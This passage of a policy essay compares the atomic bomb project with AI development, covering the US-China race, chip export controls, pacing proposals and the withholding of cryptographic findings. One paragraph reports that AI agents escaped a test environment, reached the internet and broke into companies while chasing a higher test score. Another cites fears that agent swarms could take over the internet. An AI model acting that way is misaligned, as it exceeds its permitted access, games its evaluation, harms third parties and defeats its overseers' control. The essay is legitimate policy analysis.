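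Later agreements also suggest that fear came before agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the view that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign their first agreement to limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972, nineteen years after Stalin died.

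## The race argument applied to AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the race argument to AI in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, by 2027. AGI could then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Aschenbrenner believed that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought China was behind but could steal American methods and build power stations faster than the United States. He expected the US government to take charge of the work in something like the Manhattan Project, because he thought no start-up could be trusted with it.

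Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead has time to stop and fix a dangerous system, but one only two months ahead may not dare to. He hoped that a clear American lead would persuade China to accept a deal.

### The case for keeping ahead

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The next day the journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had not shown that China was racing to AGI. Conant and Compton had also called for speed in 1942 without knowing what the German government had decided.

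Officials in Washington now mostly use the argument against regulation. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar" and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The same month Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the Trump administration was right to think America must win. When the heads of several AI companies called for limits that September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

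Some of the people asking for limits also want to stay ahead of China. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei has led the calls to slow down, holds that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company in the Senate, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether the United States should lead than about how much of its lead it can give up for safety.

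Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Cherwell and Conant faced a similar question in 1941 and 1942, but they could estimate how many bombs it would take to destroy a city, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligence.

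### Whether China is racing

Belfield wrote *Are you really in a race?* in 2022 mainly as a warning to people who work on AI. He feared that they would come to believe a rival, most likely China, had a better than 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and would talk the United States into a crash programme. If the rival was not racing, the programme would only make a dangerous technology arrive sooner. A programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $84 billion a year.

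Belfield's second historical example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to survive a Soviet attack with these missiles. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, while the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks the mistake brought the missile build-up forward by around five years.

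Commenters raised two good objections. One suspected hindsight bias, since the Manhattan Project's scientists had to weigh the possibility that their worst fears were true. Another pointed out that Belfield drew his lessons from two mistaken races and merely mentioned cases where a rival was underestimated, such as the American belief that a Soviet bomb would take a decade. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which kind of mistake is more common. His examples are therefore a good reason to check whether there is a rival, but they are weak evidence of how often there is one.

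In 2026 the United States does have a close rival in AI. The Allies had to guess at German progress from purchases of heavy water and the movements of physicists, and the project they feared employed fewer than a hundred people. By contrast, Chinese laboratories publish strong models that anyone can download and test. Even Sacks, who wants to stress how narrow the lead is, estimates that they are months behind the Americans. Nobody could have said in 1944 that Germany was only months behind.

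But a strong model is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence than a German isotope plant on the scale of Oak Ridge would have been of a race to a bomb. Such a plant would have had only one plausible wartime purpose, while a company can train a good model just to sell software. According to Hatz's review of the research, scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because the technology has so many civilian uses.

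The public evidence on China's aims is mixed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. A laboratory can pursue AGI without a state crash programme behind it, much as Szilard and Fermi worked on chain reactions before Roosevelt committed substantial money. A government can also change its plans quickly when it sees a rival getting close, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

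### How much depends on chips

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and the best come from American companies and factories in allied countries. Chinese executives have named getting these chips as their main difficulty. According to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business predicted that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term.

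These men had a reason to complain, since complaints might help get the controls lifted. But they were also admitting a weakness to their own customers and investors, which makes their statements more believable.

American policy has not been consistent. Until 13 January 2026, the US Commerce Department presumed it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the best, to China. It then began judging them case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a move from strict exclusion to managed access. In June Feith told senators that smuggling and loopholes appeared to have let through vast quantities of the most advanced American technology. By December Amodei was backing three bills on chips, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) also supports them. According to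 Parekh's *AI* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has been on the other side of the argument about China all year.

If Chinese progress depends on American chips, the United States can influence how soon China would catch up, much as the Allies set back the German reactor by cutting off its heavy water. The race argument, though, often treats the rival's speed as outside the leader's control. People who say that China is close behind and also want to sell it more chips would be helping it catch up. But restricting sales gives China more reason to develop its own chips, which it is already trying to do. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the thinking behind export controls as a zero-sum story in which whoever first reaches something like AGI wins.

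### Whether racing defeats itself

Around the turn of 2025 Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to proposals like the commission's in *The Manhattan Trap*. They did not dispute that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argued that if it would, racing to build it is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

- A rival that expects to lose everything has a motive to attack before the leader finishes.
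- Racers who cannot afford delay are more likely to build a system that they cannot control.
- Whoever did control a superintelligence would have more power than a democracy could keep in check.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race between laboratories this way. Katzke and Futerman think the race between states is a trust dilemma. The two dilemmas differ in how a country ranks the possible outcomes, as shown here for the United States.

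| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries hold back | second best | best |
| Only the United States races | best | second best |
| Both race | third | third |
| Only China races | worst | worst |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so neither side has much reason to trust a promise to hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. If the outcomes of a trust dilemma are given invented values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

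The argument works only on leaders who believe that winning the race could be a disaster for the winner. A leader who thinks careful engineering can solve the problem of control will still most want to race while the other side holds back, and so still faces a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also depends on China seeing the danger, and on each government knowing that the other sees it. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments could both see what atomic bombs did, and they still failed to agree on how to control them.

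*Situational Awareness* offers another reply, that a large lead makes a race less frantic. In a model that Hatz describes, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which gives this claim some support. But in the same model, spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging people to deploy immature systems sooner.

Whether China would slow down if others did is harder to judge than how good its models are, but there were some encouraging signs in the autumn of 2026. The Center for American Progress saw a possible opening for talks and urged both governments to discuss loss of control and the speed of development at their September dialogue. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't commit either side to slowing down, but it suggests that the two governments expect some cooperation from each other.

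Whether rivals accept an agreement also depends on its terms. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States needs to be able to threaten China's trade to get an agreement that binds both countries. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line" on chip exports. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) shows how easily opponents can present that position as an attack. Groves's uranium purchases gave Stalin similar evidence of hostility.

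Some researchers would give up the lead altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. The researchers concede that it would sacrifice the American lead, could leak sensitive information through inspections and would hurt industry and financial markets, but they prefer it because they think racing to superintelligence is riskier.

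### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

That month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and progress faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think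 tank, later proposed that the United States and China draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) went further and called for slower progress. Amodei thought a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months by hijacking its computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he wanted them to have time for it.

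Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, described what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build it first. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and letting the government block training or release. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new step.

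A ninety-day wait is half of the lead that Sacks described if that lead is six months, and a third if it is nine. If American progress stopped during each wait and China did not wait, the waits for two or three new models would use up the whole lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working in the meantime. Even so, the United States could repeat the wait alone only a few times.

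Anthropic has begun with much smaller steps. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build others, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. But weeks earlier, an outside group had found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At double speed, six months of work takes three, so a six-week delay cancels about half of the time saved.

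### Whether the proposals serve the leaders

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that a big laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would rather let people sue companies for harmful products than require official approval, and has said the laboratories are free to slow down by themselves.

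The objection about small companies is fair, but it is mainly a reason to apply the rules only to the most capable models. Some safety advocates would not accept even that, since users can remove the safeguards from small models they download. Sacks's alternative is harder to reconcile with his views on China. If a lead of six to nine months is too valuable for the government to give up, American laboratories would be just as unwise to give it up voluntarily. They also have little reason to, because each one's closest competitors are other American companies. A common rule could slow all of them without changing which is ahead. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

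Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but distrusts Amodei because he called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning. A rule that kept the companies in their present order would benefit the leading company. Mowshowitz objects instead to Amodei's strategy of staying near the front so that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this strategy also makes competitors race harder, and that the practices they copy remain inadequate.

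The warnings of 1939 to 1942 raised the same suspicion, and Szilard's sincerity was the easiest to believe because he gave up publications and worked for little money. By that standard, the AI laboratories' delays are some evidence of sincerity, but not yet much. Amodei's motives also matter less if Congress writes the rules and outsiders check compliance. Eleven weeks after his first essay, there was a voluntary accord, signed at the White House on 29 September, but no new law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of one.

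### When the builder may lose control

The threshold test in "The case for building the bomb before Germany could" weighed the chance and harm of a German bomb against the long-run harm of building one early. The Allies did not have to worry that their own bomb would act against them. An AI developer might lose control of its system, which adds to the harm of building it. It also reduces the benefit, because no one can rely on an uncontrolled system for protection from a rival.

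Let p be the chance that China gets the feared capability first if the United States holds back, and H the harm if it does. Let u be the chance that the United States loses control of what it builds in a race, and L the harm if that happens. If it keeps control, its own system prevents a share r of the harm from China's. The expected harm of each choice is then:

Hold back: p × H

Race: u × L + (1 − u) × p × (1 − r) × H

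The table shows how high p must be before racing is the better choice, if r is 0.5. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of losing control, u | If L equals H | If L is twice H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | 46% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | never |

If the United States halted outright, p could be high, since China is only months behind. This is the biggest difference from 1942, when the true chance of a German bomb was close to zero. Someone who thinks p is 80 per cent, and that a Chinese lead would be as bad as losing control, should race even at a 50 per cent risk of losing control. If they thought losing control would be twice as bad as a Chinese lead, they should refuse at any risk above 25 per cent. The argument about racing is therefore mostly about how bad a Chinese lead would be and what China would do if the United States stopped,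 and nobody has measured either. China's own system might also escape control, which makes H larger but gives the Chinese government a reason to want limits.

OpenAI's founders wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", which is a reason to worry about r even if engineers make AI want the right things. Bauschard similarly argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, there is little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

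Pacing AI development trades the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of harm from a Chinese lead. If the two disasters would be equally bad, a delay is roughly worthwhile when it lowers the first risk by more percentage points than it raises the second. A 14-day wait adds almost nothing to the second risk, but probably lowers the first only slightly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By Sacks's estimate, the entire US lead is shorter than that, so the United States could not wait that long and stay ahead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

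## Withholding AI research results

A company that does not want to slow its research can still withhold some of the results. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

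They said that the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now intend to finish the move in the first half of 2027.

### Comparison with Breit's committee

The scientists on Breit's committee acted without the government and asked to see every American paper on fission. In 2026 two companies decided what to do with their own discoveries in consultation with officials. One of the agencies involved, the National Security Agency (NSA), publicly urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It did so even though it breaks codes as well as protecting government communications, and so could have had a reason to keep a weakness quiet.

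Breit circulated sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them later. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any outside cryptographers who can check their work, or said whether they will publish it. If they have made a mistake, as Bothe did about graphite, few people could notice. The two companies could check each other's work if they found the same weaknesses, but they have not said whether they did.

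The 2026 discoveries also look easier to repeat. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were trying to measure the neutrons from fission. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

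Sacks estimated that China was six to nine months behind the United States in June. If the discoveries date from the summer or autumn and mainly require a strong enough model, a Chinese laboratory might repeat them by about the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably have switched their own systems by then, but slower organisations would still be exposed.

Breit's committee could work quietly because nobody outside the laboratories needed to act on what it withheld. By contrast, people will not replace weak cryptography unless someone warns them, and rivals will also learn from the warning that there is something to find. Flerov inferred from the silence of American journals that the Americans were hiding something, and Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible. The 2026 announcement revealed both that something was being withheld and that it was feasible.

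The companies gave away a little more when they reassured the public. They ruled out the post-quantum standards and said that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography. Rivals can use each exclusion to narrow their search. Ord describes a similar slip from 1945. The first release of Smyth's account of the bomb project mentioned reactor poisoning, in which the products of fission absorb neutrons and can stifle the chain reaction. Officials removed the sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

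But saying too little left the people at risk unsure what to do. On 2 December, three federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The companies also did not say whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects bitcoin, so bitcoin owners do not know whether the flaws put their holdings at risk.

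### Whether to slow the research itself

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, says it is unclear whether every company complied, and adds that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

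The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser thinks that slowing cryptographic research would be a mistake (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But people trust a method of encryption because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would mean less reason for trust. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, and argues that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it.

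The timing supports her. In July Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing new ones. Attacks researchers find now can still influence the choice. That month Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic therefore seems to publish attacks that endanger nobody yet and withhold those that might endanger someone, much as Breit's committee sorted papers.

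A narrow pause could still be useful, though Goldwasser is right that a pause by American companies would not bind anyone else. Once defenders know a method of encryption is weak, they can begin replacing it. Developing the attack further would teach them little more but give a thief something much more valuable to steal. That is a good reason to confine this work to a small, well-guarded team until most people have switched. The argument doesn't apply to testing the post-quantum methods, which people are about to rely on.

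### Earlier restrictions on cryptography

The US government tried to control cryptography by classifying it as a munition in 1954, which made exporting it without permission a crime. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. The NSA disliked the idea because it would help anyone hide secrets. Two years later other researchers published RSA, a practical public-key system, and the government lost its near-monopoly on advanced civilian cryptography.

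Export controls restricted products more than ideas. In the early 1990s American companies could sell only weaker encryption abroad, while campaigners printed algorithms on T-shirts and the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program on the internet. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption that police could unlock with a court order. The administration abandoned the chip in 1996 after protests, and by the end of 2000 it had lifted most controls on retail and open-source encryption.

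These controls may have delayed the spread of strong encryption, but they did not keep researchers from learning how it worked. The precedent is only partly relevant to the 2026 discoveries. Banks, companies and private citizens wanted encryption for lawful reasons, so the government was resisting enormous demand. Far fewer people have a lawful use for a method of breaking it. But a foreign intelligence agency would badly want such a method, and US export rules would not stop it from doing its own research.

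### What AI companies can keep secret

Cryptographic attacks are an unusually clear example of a dangerous result. AI companies also have more general secrets, which escape in different ways.

| What a company withholds | How it can escape | What a rival would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods for training models | Publication, theft, or staff who change jobs | Chips and data to train a model |
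| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Theft or deliberate release | Chips to run the model |
| Test results | Publication, leaks, or hints in official statements | A model capable of repeating them |

Staff moves to competitors are especially hard to prevent. A researcher who moves may have promised not to pass on secrets, but will still remember which experiments failed.

A company that guards its weights and methods perfectly can still lose some of their value, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them. The copy may be worse than the original, but its maker avoids much of the work of discovery. A company can defend against this by limiting who can use the model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this in September, when it initially offered the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model only to trusted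 testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But companies make money by letting people use their models, so they have a reason to widen access.

### How long the secrets would last

Ord uses the Manhattan Project to criticise one plan for AI safety, in which developers would first make AI more powerful and then work out how to control it shortly before it reached general intelligence. To have time for the second step, they would need a lead over their rivals, which Ord thinks leaks would remove. Even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, as the MAUD report and the news about plutonium reached the Soviets. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the work on more powerful systems.

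Much of the most important information came from a handful of spies, and they did not have to be senior. David Greenglass, a machinist, gave the Soviets details of the explosive lenses in the plutonium bomb. Soviet recruiters seldom offered scientists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better. Ord concedes that the Soviets may have been unusually successful because they could recruit from Communist organisations in the West, but he suspects that a belief in open technology could now lead people to leak in the same way.

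A rival that obtains a leaked idea still needs time to catch up. The Soviets had the MAUD summary in 1941 but did not test their first bomb until 1949, because they still had to decide to build the factories and then build them. Similarly, a rival that learns how an American model was trained still needs enough chips to train its own. Stolen weights are more dangerous because the thief can skip the training.

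Ord's advice about safety research is still sound even if leaks are slower than he expects. If Sacks is right about the American lead, a company that left safety research until the end would have less than a year to work on it, even with no leaks.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can do harm even when it works. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it can severely damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

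The bomb project shows how withholding research can damage deliberation. When Bush briefed Roosevelt on the MAUD report, Roosevelt assigned nuclear policy to a small high-level committee. Bush then told the scientists to help make the bomb and not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake. The scientists did much of the most insightful thinking about the bomb's consequences, while the politicians spent very little time considering them. The government could have asked the scientists for written advice without promising to follow it.

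Something similar may be happening with AI. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials handled the encryption discoveries. Even if officials are making good decisions, Congress is debating whether to regulate AI without knowing how much the government already regulates it. Hidden restrictions also don't build trust abroad, since China has no reason to match American restraint it cannot see.

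These costs depend on what a company or government withholds. Debating AI policy is much harder for the public without test results that show how dangerous the models are, but it doesn't require a working method of breaking encryption.

### Classifying AI research

So far the companies have withheld their results voluntarily, as Breit's contributors did. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the US government could compel them to do so, using the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a model. Under that law, information about designing or making atomic weapons is "born secret", or classified from the moment someone produces it, even if it comes from a professor or a company working without government money.

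The main obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. On Mark and Scher's reading, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm.

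Only one court has ruled directly on born secrets. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing information about how to develop the bomb.

Mark and Scher thought censoring AI research would be harder to justify than censoring bomb research, because in September 2025 nobody had demonstrated that AI could be destructive. The government has more evidence now, including the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and the cryptographic weaknesses. Its strongest case would probably be for suppressing a working attack on encryption that people depend on. Suppressing a better training method would be much harder to justify, because the method's danger depends on what someone later does with it.

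The law may also treat methods and weights differently. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption algorithm he had written. In 1996 a federal court in California agreed that the code was speech, though the ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably does not protect weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human can read as an argument. If they are right, the government would find it easiest to restrict weights, which are what a rival would most like to steal.

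Congress would have to pass a new law for either kind of restriction, and the usual rulemaking process might then be too slow. Mark and Scher list up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a final review. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule. Sacks estimates that the whole American lead over China is about that long. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. But the procedure also gives outsiders a chance to object, which would matter a good deal if the agency could stop researchers from publishing.

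## Where atomic bombs and AI differ, and what each difference changes

The law that made bomb research secret from the moment it was created fits AI poorly, and critics say the same of most ideas borrowed from nuclear history. In 2025 Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and found broad agreement that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, could shift the balance of power and could do global harm. Hatz also found agreement on the main differences: AI is software, it advances faster, companies lead the work, inspectors would find it hard to monitor, and no event has produced agreement about its danger as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

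Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because many of its uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. It supplies concepts such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which some strategists have adapted from mutually assured destruction. Under it, each country gives up on dominating through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. The comparison also supplies warnings. Many of the 43 works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, and most of those works stress how badly the model would fit. Finally, the history makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up the bomb. But a proposal that is taken seriously can still be unworkable, as the Baruch Plan was.

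Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, judge the differences more important than the similarities. They want governments to agree on how to behave with AI instead of trying to lock down its development. One precedent they cite is the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limits what warships do near each other but not the ships themselves. Some of the differences they list count against restricting AI, but others count in favour of it.

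### Purpose, ownership, agreement and visibility

A government that gave up the atomic bomb in 1942 would have lost a weapon and delayed some reactors. AI has uses across the economy, and Klyman and Piliero point out that no setting separates the peaceful uses from the harmful ones. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. In nuclear energy, by contrast, they see a hard line between running a power station and making bomb material.

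That line was much less clear to Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants in 1946, but governments have made it clearer since. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Governments might draw a line for AI too, for instance at a certain model size, but it would be cruder, because a model just below the line could still do harm.

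Restricting AI would also mean losing more benefits than restricting atomic bombs would have. If stronger models would have sped up a cure, people will die waiting for it. The comparison in "The race argument applied to AI" left out this loss. If we call it B, the expected harm of holding back rises from p × H to p × H + B. B is small for a delay of a few months but could be large for a halt of several decades.

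Private ownership has more mixed effects. The US government was the only American builder of the bomb, so one order from Roosevelt could have stopped it. In 2023, by Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. No single person can stop all these companies, and each has competitors to fear. But governments find it easier to restrict companies than themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The officials who could have ended the bomb project in 1944 had spent the money on it, while an AI regulator would have no such stake. Hatz finds the research on domestic safety rules quite optimistic. One proposal borrows a principle from nuclear regulation, that a developer must show that certain risks fall below a set limit. Domestic rules don't help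 much between countries, because each government may still want its own companies to win.

Experts disagree about AI more than they did about the bomb after 1945. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI, cites this survey and describes a broad consensus that the threat is significant. Hatz lists the lack of consensus as a main difference from the nuclear case. Both descriptions are fair, because many experts think a catastrophe is possible but disagree about how likely it is and what to do about it.

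Klyman and Piliero also note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. In this respect, AI in 2026 looks more like fission in 1939 than the bomb in 1946. Governments will find it harder to agree on limits without an event like Hiroshima, but limits are no less justified. Fermi and Szilard also disagreed about precautions in early 1939, and Szilard was right to want them.

Rivals can see each other's AI work much better than the Allies could see German nuclear research, so a country is less likely to race against a rival program that does not exist. But a finished model is much easier to copy than a bomb factory. Intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing when reactors, fuel or centrifuges cross a border. Once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can remove its safeguards with cheap further training.

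| Difference | Atomic bomb, 1939–46 | AI in 2026 | Effect on the case for restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | A weapon, with reactors as a by-product | Useful across the economy | Weakens it, because lawful demand is huge and harmful uses are hard to separate |
| Benefits forgone | Mainly a delay to reactors and medical isotopes | Whatever stronger general models would add | Weakens it, especially for a long halt |
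| Builders | Governments | Mostly companies | Strengthens it within a country, with little effect between countries |
| Expert agreement | Divided in 1939, broad after Hiroshima | Divided over the odds and the remedy | Makes limits harder to agree on, but no less justified |
| Visibility | Secret plants | Products on sale, which are easy to copy | Strengthens it before a model's release, weakens it afterwards |

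### Chips compared with uranium

Klyman and Piliero accept one similarity that is encouraging for supporters of controls. Both technologies need physical inputs that few countries can produce: enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and advanced chips for a frontier model. The United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI.

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium was. Groves could not keep his uranium monopoly because low-grade ore is common. Chips have to be manufactured, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. According to MIRI's draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them. This bottleneck may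 not last, because China's own chip industry is growing. While it lasts, it gives governments strong leverage, because AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years and a country that cannot buy new ones will fall behind.

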